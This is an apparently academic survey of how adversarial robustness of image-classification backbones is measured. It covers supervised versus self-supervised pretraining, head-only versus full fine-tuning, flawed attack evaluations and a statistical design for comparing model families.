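| Supervised | 35.3 | 36.9 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 37.0 |
| SimCLR | 26.6 | 23.5 | 8.9 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| SwAV | 26.5 | 21.0 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 46.7 |
| DINO | 25.7 | 22.3 | 11.5 | 65.6 | 55.6 |

The supervised model comes first on CIFAR-10 and last on Caltech-101 and Flowers, under the same attack and with the same kind of head. It also comes last on the car, aircraft and food datasets. The order of the self-supervised models changes much less, so it is mainly the comparison between supervised and self-supervised pretraining, the study's main subject, that doesn't carry over.

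The rank correlations calculated from this table are between 0.67 and 0.79 for ImageNet and each smaller dataset, but only 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101. Averaging over nine datasets hides such disagreements, so a researcher choosing a backbone for one task can't rely on the correlation for the average.

Increasing the budget of an unreliable attack can also reverse the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the supervised model had 42.8% accuracy under single-step FGSM at 0.25/255, the highest of the eight models. At 1/255 its accuracy fell to 29.7%, the lowest, while accuracy rose for the other seven, from 33.0% to 53.8% in the case of Barlow Twins. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 0.25/255 is also allowed at 1/255, so the single step must have overshot the changes that fool these seven models. With 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, accuracy fell to 0.03% or below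 for all eight.

The ranking under the weaker FGSM test nearly reversed after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The supervised model fell from first to last, at 62.3%, and SwAV rose from last to first, going from 19.4% to 79.9%. This fits the idea that head-only results don't predict fine-tuned ones. But FGSM takes a single gradient step, so fine-tuning might have made some models look robust only by making their gradients less useful to the attack.

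### Transformers, segmentation and detection

Two of the self-supervised methods, DINO and MoCoV3, also have published vision transformers. The smaller transformer of each pair is about the size of ResNet-50, and ViT-B is about four times as large. On ImageNet, changing the architecture seemed to have opposite effects:

| | ResNet-50 | Smaller transformer | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, accuracy lost over all attacks | 55% | 46% | 42% |
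| MoCoV3, accuracy lost over all attacks | 46% | 61% | 51% |
| DINO, accuracy left by PGD at 0.25/255 | 25.7% | 51.0% | 57.9% |
| MoCoV3, accuracy left by PGD at 0.25/255 | 42.4% | 33.4% | 45.1% |

The smaller transformers support this under both measures. But MoCoV3's ViT-B does worse than its ResNet-50 on average and slightly better under PGD. Part of the difference comes from universal perturbations that were designed for convolutional networks and that the researchers had to adapt for transformers. One family of these, FFF, barely affected the transformers, lowering the accuracy of DINO's ViT-B only from 78.0% to 77.5%. Another, ASV, reduced all four transformers to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

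The PGD results at 1/255 also fail a basic check, that more steps should not make an attack weaker. The smaller DINO transformer had 0.00% accuracy after 20 steps but 3.84% after 40, and single-step FGSM left it at 0.97%. The effects of architecture may be real, but the evidence that they depend on the pretraining method is weak, because it comes from one model of each kind and from attacks that gave inconsistent results.

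Çağatan and colleagues also tested the backbones in systems for segmentation, which labels every pixel, and detection, which finds and labels objects. In segmentation on the Pascal VOC images, with frozen backbones, all eight systems lost between 73% and 78% of their score on average across the attacks. They suggest that attacks on such systems mainly exploit the segmentation layers. But several attacks reduced every system's score almost to zero and one hardly affected any, so the averages could differ little between backbones.

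In person detection, again with frozen backbones, Barlow Twins lost 75% and VICReg 84%. If these two backbones are as similar as their classification results suggest, most of that gap must come from chance in training the detectors or running the attacks, and differences of a few points between the other backbones would mean very little. On COCO, which has more varied objects, the supervised model was the least robust, losing 67%, compared with 50% for Barlow Twins.

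### Tracing the errors to the head or the backbone

To find out why head-only results differ, the same study measured how far the weaker FGSM attack moves the feature vector $\phi$ and the logits $z$. It used two ratios, with a prime marking the attacked image:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(z, z'))}{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(\phi, \phi'))}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|z - z'\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|\phi-\phi'\|_2}.$$

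The ratio $D$ compares changes of direction, and the ratio $M$ compares distances. After head-only retraining on CIFAR-10, SwAV had $D = 3.1$ and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had $D = 1.5$ and lost 58%. Linear fits using both ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between models with frozen backbones, compared with 5% to 52% after full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that an unstable head causes much of the accuracy loss when the backbone is frozen.

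With two ratios and eight models, a fit to unrelated numbers would explain 29% of the variation on average. It would explain at least 56% about one time in eight, so only the upper end of the reported range is strong evidence.

A more basic problem with the ratios is that $M$ and $D$ can both change when the predicted labels don't. $M$ grows with the scale of the head's weights and offsets, which has no effect on the labels. $D$ doesn't depend on that scale, but adding the same large constant to every logit makes $z$ and $z'$ point in almost the same direction, so $D$ falls towards zero even though all labels and probabilities stay the same. The study also interprets its results inconsistently, taking a high $D$ as a sign of instability in the head in its text but calling ratios above 1.5 "backbone dominant" in its table.

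### Robustness during full fine-tuning

Robustness changes during full fine-tuning, so there is no single result to which a head-only score could carry over. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked these changes in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, using a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They adapted this backbone to five datasets with clean training images, using head-only retraining, full fine-tuning and five methods that update a small number of weights inside the network. During training, they attacked the network at intervals, at first every 50 steps, with 15-step PGD at 1/255.

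On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for full fine-tuning and several of the other methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Two researchers who fine-tune the same backbone on the same images could therefore report robust accuracies that differ by a factor of 2.5 only because one stopped earlier. Most of this drop comes after clean accuracy has nearly stopped rising, so the usual practice of training until clean accuracy levels off produces a less robust network.

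To compare methods over the whole of training, Li and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy for every saved network. They kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. Here are four of the seven methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (updates only the offsets) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
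| Compacter (adds small trainable layers) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Head-only retraining | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Compacter was fifth of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 but first on the last three datasets, where it led BitFit by only 0.01. A ranking from CIFAR-10 alone would have missed that Compacter did best on those three. Full fine-tuning beat head-only retraining on all five datasets, so that result would have carried over. The area is a somewhat optimistic measure because it uses the networks that did best on the test images, and a practitioner would have to choose when to stop training without those images.

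Starting from a backbone with some robustness doesn't prevent the loss. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) found that models trained to be robust on ImageNet did not keep that robustness when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They studied corrupted images rather than adversarial ones.

### Adversarial fine-tuning and the choice of schedule

A researcher can try to prevent the loss by fine-tuning all the weights on adversarial examples. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) did this with six standard backbones and five datasets in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. Training at the full perturbation budget from the start often failed. A standard Swin transformer fine-tuned on aircraft photographs at 4/255 reached only 7.7% clean accuracy. Networks trained this way began learning the task only after about 10 of the 50 passes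 through the data for Caltech256, and after more than 30 for the aircraft photographs.

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, raises the perturbation budget steadily until epoch 37, and keeps it at the full value for the rest. With this schedule, the Swin network reached 73.8% clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset, and its robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 32.0%.

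The schedule also changed which backbone looked best. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255 on Stanford Cars and Caltech256, in per cent:

| Backbone | Cars, fixed budget | Cars, schedule | Caltech256, fixed budget | Caltech256, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 43.2 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Swin | 29.7 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| ViT | 4.9 | 19.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 3.0 | 58.6 | 15.5 | 46.6 |
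| ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 1.6 | 74.1 | 42.1 | 52.7 |

On the car photographs, the CLIP version of ConvNeXt ranked last with the fixed budget and first by 15 points with the schedule. The rank correlation between the two recipes is −0.31 on the car photographs and 0.83 on Caltech256, where the fixed budget caused fewer failures. A low score after adversarial fine-tuning may therefore reflect a recipe that didn't suit the backbone, and a comparison of backbones with one recipe may not hold for another.

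All these robust accuracies come from ten steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a fairly weak attack, so they are probably too high. The large differences on the car photographs are unlikely to disappear under AutoAttack, but the gaps of a point or less on Caltech256 easily could.

### Expected robustness

Epsilon-Scheduling did not always raise robust accuracy. The fixed budget gave a higher figure in 9 of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at 4/255. To compare such cases, Ngnawé and colleagues introduce expected robustness, the average height of the robustness curve $R(\varepsilon)$ between zero and the target budget $\varepsilon_g$:

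$$E = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(\frac{r_i}{\varepsilon_g},\, 1\right).$$

The second form follows from the definition of $r_i$ as the smallest budget that fools the model on image $i$. An image counts as 1 if the model still classifies it correctly under the whole target budget, as one half if the smallest budget that fools the model is half the target, and as 0 if the model misclassifies it unaltered.

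By this measure, the schedule did better in all 30 combinations. For ResNet-50 on Caltech256, the schedule gave higher expected robustness than the fixed budget (55.7% against 53.7%) and higher clean accuracy (76.6% against 67.5%), but lower robust accuracy (34.7% against 40.0%).

Expected robustness can also hide a complete failure at the full attack budget. Of the earlier models, A has 80% accuracy up to 3/255 and none beyond, while B has 60% up to 6/255. With a target of 4/255, A's expected robustness is $0.8 \times 3/4 = 60\%$, and B's is also 60%. But under an attack that uses the full 4/255, A's accuracy is zero and B's is still 60%.

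Ngnawé and colleagues describe expected robustness as more realistic, because real inputs may or may not be altered. It would suit a setting where perturbation sizes vary independently of the classifier. An attacker who is allowed 4/255 has no reason to use less if less would fail, so expected robustness can't replace robust accuracy at the target budget.

The same study suggests that adversarial pretraining still helps after fine-tuning, but that the size of the advantage depends on the dataset. At 4/255, an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the fixed budget reached 62.0% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset, 68.4% on the cars dataset and 67.1% on Caltech256. The standard ConvNeXt, fine-tuned with whichever recipe worked better for it, reached 38.0%, 57.7% and 61.5%. The adversarially pretrained model's lead therefore ranged from 24 points on the aircraft dataset to less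 than 6 on Caltech256.

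## How these choices bias published comparisons

Each evaluation shortcut has a typical effect on reported accuracy under attack, and most can also change which model ranks first.

| Choice | Effect on the reported accuracy | When it can reverse a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Raises it | The attack fails more often on one model than on another |
| Fewer classes, original head | Raises it or leaves it the same, on the same images | The attacker can reach few wrong classes on one model and many on another |
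| Retrained head | Raises or lowers it | The training recipe suits one backbone better than another |
| Only correctly classified images | Raises it | The models differ in clean accuracy |
| Few random images | Adds chance error in either direction | The models' true accuracies are close |
| Few pretrained models | Leaves each model's score unchanged | The models are untypical of the kinds they stand for |

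A shortcut in testing biases a comparison unless it shifts every model's score by the same amount, so giving every model the same test, a defence papers often use, does not by itself remove the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) tested four adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with both PGD and AutoAttack. Accuracy was 0.6, 1.2, 2.1 and 5.2 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The order of the four networks stayed the same, but gaps this uneven could easily reverse the order of two networks a few points apart.

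The effects of shortcuts also add up. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 40 of them would survive a strong attack, so its robust accuracy is 40%. If a researcher uses a weak attack that 48 images survive, and counts only the initially correct images, the reported figure is 48 out of 80, or 60%. Sun and colleagues used this denominator to take clean accuracy out of the comparison. A reader can undo that step by multiplying by the clean accuracy, but can't undo the effect of the weak attack.

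### Three fine-tuned models on four datasets

John and Behmanush wanted to help researchers choose a robust pretrained model. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (which passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block) and MobileNet-V2 (a small network designed for phones). They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and MNIST, for 60 epochs each. Then they attacked the twelve trained networks with FGSM, PGD and random noise, using perturbation budgets between 0.001 and 0.5, and reported the lowest and highest accuracy over those budgets.

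These are the lowest accuracies under PGD. The last column gives the share of test images in the commonest class, which matters below.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-V2 | Commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1% |
| SVHN | 34.2% | 28.3% | 22.8% | about 20% |
| MNIST | 31.9% | 21.2% | 69.6% | about 11% |

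ResNet-50 leads on the three colour datasets, and MobileNet leads on MNIST by almost 38 points. John and Behmanush conclude that robustness depends on the dataset, and that MobileNet defends well on MNIST. But MobileNet's position on MNIST changes with the attack, as the lowest accuracies for all three show:

| MNIST | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3% | 36.9% | 31.9% |
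| DenseNet-121 | 24.7% | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.1% | 10.2% | 69.6% |

MobileNet ranks first under noise and PGD and last under FGSM. If all three attacks stayed within the same limits, a model's robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure in its row. That would put DenseNet first, with at most 21.2%, and limit MobileNet to 10.2%.

### What the sanity checks reveal

Several of these results fail the basic checks for a broken attack.

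The clearest failure is at the smallest budgets. ResNet-50 has 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its best accuracy under random noise is 51.2%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour level, and it is even smaller on the other common pixel scales. PGD can greatly reduce accuracy with a perturbation that small, as it did for the supervised ResNet-50 that Çağatan and colleagues tested, but random noise can't plausibly reduce it by 41 points.

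Unless the noise tests left out the small budgets, something other than the noise probably lowered the accuracy. The attack code may have resized or rescaled the images differently from the training code. Running the attack code with a budget of zero would have shown whether it did. If the preprocessing was wrong, part of the ranking reflects each network's accuracy on badly prepared images. On MNIST, MobileNet's best accuracy under PGD is 91.1% and ResNet-50's is 59.0%, so most of MobileNet's lead was already present at the mildest setting.

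PGD also looks too weak. FGSM takes a single step, yet it reached a lower minimum accuracy than PGD in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, even random noise reduced accuracy to 7.3%, compared with 31.9% for PGD.

At the other end of the range, if the budget limits the change to each pixel value, 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough to turn every image the same grey. Worst-case accuracy then can't exceed the share of the most common class. All twelve PGD minima in the table above are higher than that. On MNIST, for example, the limit is about 11%, so MobileNet's 69.6% is not its worst-case accuracy.

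John and Behmanush don't say which norm or pixel scale they used for their budget of 0.5, so the grey image may not have been within it. Even so, their CIFAR-10 accuracies of 14% to 23% for networks trained on clean images suggest that the attack missed many adversarial examples. If they attacked images after the usual ImageNet rescaling, 0.5 corresponds to about 29/255, more than three times the standard CIFAR-10 budget. If 0.5 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, it matches the budget at which the RobustBench package page on PyPI lists a standard network with 0.00% robust accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* also fell from 89.4% to 0.0% under maximum-norm PGD.

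There are also signs of clerical errors. DenseNet's minimum and maximum results under noise match those under FGSM to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On SVHN, noise affected the other two networks much less than FGSM did, so the DenseNet noise entries may be FGSM results. The text gives MobileNet's clean accuracy as 68.17% to 90.13%, while the table of clean results runs from 61.09% to 99.49%.

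### What the study leaves open, and what survives

Apart from the norm and the pixel scale, John and Behmanush don't state the number or size of the PGD steps, how many images they attacked, or whether they trained the whole network or only the head. They list the epoch with the best clean results for each network, which ranges from 17 to 60, but don't say whether they attacked the network from that epoch. Robust accuracy can change a lot during fine-tuning even after clean accuracy levels off, so the choice of epoch could also affect the comparison.

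Because of limited computing power, they tested only three of the six architectures they had planned to reuse from an earlier comparison of clean accuracy. But a better attack would have added little computation. Training three architectures for 60 epochs on each of these four datasets takes about 42 million forward and backward passes if all the weights are updated. A 100-step PGD attack on 1,000 images for each of the twelve resulting networks takes 1.2 million, about 3% as many.

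The results on unaltered images are mostly reliable. ResNet-50 had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and its four-point lead on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the sampling error. But each network was trained only once, and choosing the best epoch may have slightly inflated all of their scores.

Ranked by lowest accuracy, ResNet-50 comes first, DenseNet second and MobileNet third under both FGSM and PGD on all three colour datasets. The ranking by highest accuracy sometimes differs. DenseNet leads on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, and ResNet-50 comes last on SVHN under PGD. The consistent ranking by lowest accuracy doesn't establish how robust the networks are relative to each other. Standard networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at large budgets, so the differences may show only how badly the attack failed on each network. The ranking also matches the one for clean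 accuracy.

The advice to choose a model to suit the task is probably right, though the best support for it comes from a much larger study of fine-tuning by Li and colleagues. They made about 2,100 adversarial assessments of 231 models and found that the best fine-tuning method varied with the task. They compared fine-tuning methods rather than architectures, so their result doesn't confirm the recommendations to use ResNet-50 or MobileNet.

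John and Behmanush also say that the adversarial accuracy of ResNet-50 and MobileNet is lower on smaller datasets. Their experiments can't show this, because they never varied the size of a dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, but adversarial accuracy is far lower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

### A new head on robust backbones

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, by Kai Wang, uses similarly modest resources (a single RTX 4090 graphics card) but a much more careful evaluation. It freezes the backbones of published, adversarially trained models and adds a new head. For ImageNet, the head trains for two epochs on adversarial versions of 10,000 images, ten per class.

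The new head bases its decision on distance. Each class $k$ has a prototype $c_k$, a typical feature vector for the class, and the logit is

$$z_k(x) = -\|\phi(x) - c_k\|_2,$$

so the label is the class with the nearest prototype. Kai Wang argues that distances react less to changes in the features than the dot products in an ordinary linear head do, which makes a distance-based head more robust but worse at telling similar classes apart.

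With fixed prototypes, this argument can't be the whole explanation. Squaring the distances doesn't change which is smallest, and

$$-\|\phi(x) - c_k\|_2^2 = 2c_k \cdot \phi(x) - \|c_k\|_2^2 - \|\phi(x)\|_2^2.$$

A distance-based head scores class $k$ by $-\|z - c_k\|_2^2 = 2c_k^\top z - \|c_k\|_2^2 - \|z\|_2^2$, where $z$ is the image's feature vector. The last term is the same for every class, so a linear head with weights $2c_k$ and offsets $-\|c_k\|_2^2$ gives every image the same label as the distance-based head and has the same true robust accuracy. A distance-based head can be more robust than a particular linear head with different boundaries, but it can't be more robust than every linear head. If an attack succeeds less often against the distance-based head than against the equivalent linear head, the difference is due to a weakness in the attack.

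The study's full method doesn't use fixed prototypes. It combines two kinds with a small trained layer: a running average of each class's feature vectors, collected during training, and an average over the current batch of test images, grouped by the labels that the original head predicts. Here are the ImageNet results at 4/255, on 5,000 validation images:

| Base model | Clean, original head | Clean, new head | Robust, original head | Robust, new head | Net gain in images |
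|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.5% | 78.0% | 58.3% | 60.6% | 115 |
| ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | 77.8% | 76.1% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 100 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 75 |
| ViT-B | 68.0% | 67.7% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 135 |

The gains at 8/255 were 1.6 to 5.6 points for four CIFAR-10 models and 0.4 to 1.8 points for three CIFAR-100 models. Clean accuracy fell on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by as much as 4.4 points for ConvNeXt-T.

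### Are the gains larger than the sampling error?

A single accuracy near 50% on 5,000 images has an interval of about 1.4 points either way, but both heads were tested on the same images, so the uncertainty in the gain depends on how many images their results differ on. The gain on ConvNeXt-T is 1.5 points, or 75 images, and its interval excludes zero unless the results differ on more than about 1,465 images. They probably differ on far fewer, because the heads share a backbone and the new one partly relies on the old one's predictions. The evidence for the other ImageNet gains is stronger.

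The smallest CIFAR-100 gain, however, is only 0.4 points, or 10 of 2,500 images. That could easily be chance if the heads disagree on more than about 26 images.

Comparisons with other papers are less precise. The study estimates that its scores are about half a point above the public leaderboard's, but this doesn't hold for every model. For its seven original CIFAR models and the two large ImageNet ones, its scores range from 1.4 points below the leaderboard's to 0.6 above. PyPI's table gives Swin-L 59.68% and the MeanSparse ConvNeXt-L 58.22%, whereas in the study ConvNeXt-L is narrowly ahead. Different test images could explain this. The new Swin-L score of 60.6% is only 0.9 points above the leaderboard's figure for the original model.

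### Was the attack adapted to the new head?

Each test image's group depends on the original head's top class, so a tiny change can move the image to another group and shift the prototypes abruptly. Gradients don't capture such jumps, so according to the study, an ordinary evaluation would give a false sense of security. The study therefore computes adversarial images on two surrogates and tests them on the real model. One is the network with its original head. The other has the new head but assigns each image to all the groups in proportion to their probabilities, so the prototypes change smoothly. The study then runs Square Attack directly on the real model.

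Adapting the attack to the defence matters because gains of this size have disappeared before. RobustBench lists several components added to robust CIFAR-10 models, and gives both the AutoAttack result and the lowest known accuracy for each. Its CIFAR-100 leaderboard has another example. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of the features around their mean, and the neural ODE block processes features by solving a differential equation.

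| Addition | Base model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All four additions seemed to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks all four models were slightly less robust than the ones they were built on. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack replaced the unhelpful gradient with a usable approximation. For the ODE block, it included adversarial images computed on the base model. Kai Wang's evaluation also uses such images, through its first surrogate. The new head has therefore already faced a kind of attack that defeated an earlier addition,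 which counts in its favour.

The study describes its final score as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. If that means the lowest accuracy under any single attack, the score can still overstate robustness. For example, two attacks that each break 40 of 100 images leave 60% accuracy separately, but only 20% together if they break different images. The surrogates may also miss adversarial images that an attack on the real model would find, for instance if that attack checked every intermediate image instead of only the last one.

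A less familiar problem is that the new head classifies images in batches, so an image's label can depend on the other images in its batch. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that it doesn't. With batches of 64 random images and a thousand classes, about 94% of images would be the only one in their predicted class. Their batch prototype would then be their own feature vector, which may bias the new head towards the old head's prediction. The study doesn't report how the results change with batch size or composition.

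### What caused the gains

Even if the gains survive further attacks, the distance-based decision may not have caused them. The original heads had no additional training, while the new ones were trained on adversarial images with a recent loss function. The study didn't retrain an ordinary linear head on the same 10,000 images with the same loss, which would have separated the effect of the training from that of the decision rule.

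Its closest substitute comes from removing or replacing parts of the method on Swin-L. Using only distance to simple prototypes lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points compared with the original head, and replacing distances with dot products in the full method lowered it by 3.0. The complete method's gain of 2.3 points fell to 0.1 (5 images) without the class averages and to 0.5 (25 images) without the trained mixing layer. The improvement on this model therefore depends on the whole combination.

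A reader can reasonably infer that the new heads withstood these particular attacks better than the original heads, with some loss of clean accuracy. The backbones were frozen, so the results don't show that their features became more robust. The results also don't show that the method would help most robust models, because four ImageNet models are a small sample however they were chosen. The study describes the models as randomly selected in one place, but elsewhere says that it deliberately chose diverse architectures.

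## Designing an evaluation that supports general conclusions

A general conclusion needs repeated measurements of whatever it generalises over. The claim "transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after head-only retraining" covers many models, sets of classes and photographs, so testing it takes several of each. Before running anything, the researcher should write the claim down and name what it covers:

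- the models, for instance all downloadable ImageNet backbones with 20 to 100 million weights;
- the classes, for instance any ten of ImageNet's thousand;
- the images, for instance photographs like those in the validation set;
- the attacks, for instance any white-box attack within 4/255.

Classes and images are easy to sample at random, but models are harder because the only weights available to download are those someone chose to publish. The researcher can still list every downloadable model that fits a fixed rule, then test all of them or a random sample. Near-duplicates such as Barlow Twins and VICReg should count as one model.

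Retraining one model with new random seeds doesn't show how much robustness varies across a family of models. Habibi and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.76 points over five trained copies of their oscillator network. But the four versions of the Swin-B transformer in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet list, which come from different research groups, range from 38.3% to 56.2% in robust accuracy.

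Attacks need different treatment. Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change, so the researcher should combine several attacks rather than average over them.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design tests every model on every class subset, using the same images for each model. If each model is instead tested on its own subset, the effect of the model is mixed with the effect of the classes. For example, if one model family were tested on vehicles and the other on animals, the 23-point gap between those groups in Tian and colleagues' figures would look like a difference between the families.

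Crossing models with subsets, so that every model is tested on every subset, removes the effect of shared difficulty from the comparison between families, since a hard subset lowers both families' scores. It also shows whether the difference between families varies across subsets. Suppose transformers lead by 8, 2, 5 and 1 points on four subsets. The average lead is 4 points, but a test on only one subset could have found a lead as small as 1 point or as large as 8.

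### A budget for comparing two families

Let $m$ be the number of models per family, $s$ the number of class subsets and $n$ the number of images per subset. The true robust accuracies of models within a family have standard deviation $\sigma_M$, and the true difference between the families has standard deviation $\sigma_S$ across subsets. If errors on images are independent, the standard error of the measured difference is given by

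$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{2\sigma_M^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{s} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{m\,s\,n},$$

where $p$ is the robust accuracy.

Suppose $\sigma_M = 4$ points, $\sigma_S = 3$ points and $p = 50\%$, so that $p(1-p)$ is 2,500 in squared percentage points. With one model per family, one subset and 1,000 images, the three terms are 32, 9 and 5, and the square root of their sum is 6.8 points. With five models per family, four subsets and 100 images per subset, the terms are 6.4, 2.25 and 2.5, and the square root of their sum is 3.3 points.

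| Models per family | Subsets | Images per subset | Images attacked, all models | Standard error for these models and subsets | Standard error for the families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Using ten times as many images barely improves the comparison of families, while the crossed design halves the error with a fifth as many attacks as the middle row. The middle row would also need at least 200 classes, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. The fifth column keeps only the last term of the formula, so it applies to a claim about exactly these models and subsets. For that claim, 10,000 images are the best choice.

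With a standard error of 3.3 points, a test would usually detect a true difference only if it were at least about 9 points, compared with 19 for the design in the top row. Detecting a 2-point difference would take at least 63 models per family, even with unlimited classes and images. Published gaps between Swin and ConvNeXt are also about 2 points, so comparing a few downloaded models from each family can't show which is more robust.

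One solution is to train the models in pairs, one from each family, using the same recipe within each pair. The spread of the within-pair differences then replaces the first term, and it may be much smaller. However, the conclusion covers only the recipes used.

Real image errors are correlated, because models tend to fail on the same photographs. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between two models of the same family on one image, and $\rho_b$ the correlation between models of different families. The last term becomes

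$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{s\,n}\left[\frac{1-\rho_w}{m} + \rho_w - \rho_b\right].$$

If both correlations are 0.5, shared difficulty cancels and the crossed design's standard error falls from 3.3 to 3.1 points. If they are 0.6 within a family and 0.4 between families, the standard error rises to 3.5 points. In that case some photographs are especially hard for one family, and only adding images, not models, averages that out.

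After the experiment, measured spreads should replace the assumed ones. The spread of the models' averages within each family gives the uncertainty from the models, and the spread of the family difference across subsets gives the uncertainty from the classes. Adding the two squared standard errors counts the image noise twice, so it slightly overestimates the total uncertainty. With only one model per family, $\sigma_M$ cannot be estimated from the data.

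### The protocol, step by step

1. Run the original head as a control, ignoring the logits of all classes outside the subset. This takes no training and shows what the published network can already do on the smaller task. If a retrained head scores much lower on the same images, the new head is responsible, because the backbone hasn't changed. Self-supervised backbones have no original head, so they need a thousand-class head trained by the same rule as the others.

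2. Train several heads per backbone, say three, with different seeds. One tuning rule should apply to all backbones: the same number of trials, the same kind of validation images and the same criterion for stopping. Report the average and the spread of the heads, since picking the best one on the test images inflates the score. Extra heads help most in comparisons of individual backbones. In a comparison of families, much of the variation between heads already averages out over models and subsets.

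3. Repeat this on several class subsets, drawn at random before anyone has seen a result. Four subsets of ten classes, with no class used twice, cover 40 of ImageNet's thousand. Publish the class names, or the random seed that produced them.

4. Attack strongly and check the attack. AutoAttack is a sensible default for ordinary networks, but the implementation matters too, as Cinà and colleagues found. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, PGD left a robust network with 58% accuracy and two versions of Auto-PGD left it with 52%. New heads also need a rerun with the logits divided by ten or a hundred, in case training has saturated them.

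5. Compare models on paired images, and publish the result for every image, model and head, so that other researchers can also group the models differently.

6. Report each subset separately, along with how well the rankings agree. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 100 images per subset, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so two subsets can rank similar models differently by chance. Splitting each subset's images into random halves and comparing the rankings from the halves shows how much disagreement chance alone produces.

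7. Confirm the conclusion on models and datasets held back from the start. For example, the researcher could set aside two backbones per family and one dataset of a different kind, write down the predicted ranking, and only then test them. A conclusion about full fine-tuning needs its own confirmation, since the rank correlations that Çağatan and colleagues found for head-only retraining were much weaker after fine-tuning under image-specific attacks.

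For ten backbones, four subsets and four heads each (the original and three new ones), this means attacking 16,000 combinations of image and classifier. If half of them survive, running Auto-PGD and Square Attack on those takes about 56 million passes through the networks. That is as many as a 100-step PGD attack on the whole ImageNet validation set needs for five or six models.

### A version for a small computing budget

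A researcher with one graphics card can avoid all training and tuning by comparing a few named models that already have ImageNet heads, instead of adding new ones. A random sample of 500 validation images from all thousand classes is enough to detect large differences. If two models' results differ on 100 of those images, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about ±3.9 percentage points.

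The attack can also use less compute. In one analysis, Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss with only three target classes and 20 steps for each. This takes about 120 passes per image, and the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. They tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, so on ImageNet the researcher should also run the full AutoAttack on 50 of the images, chosen at random. The whole evaluation takes roughly a million passes for four models.

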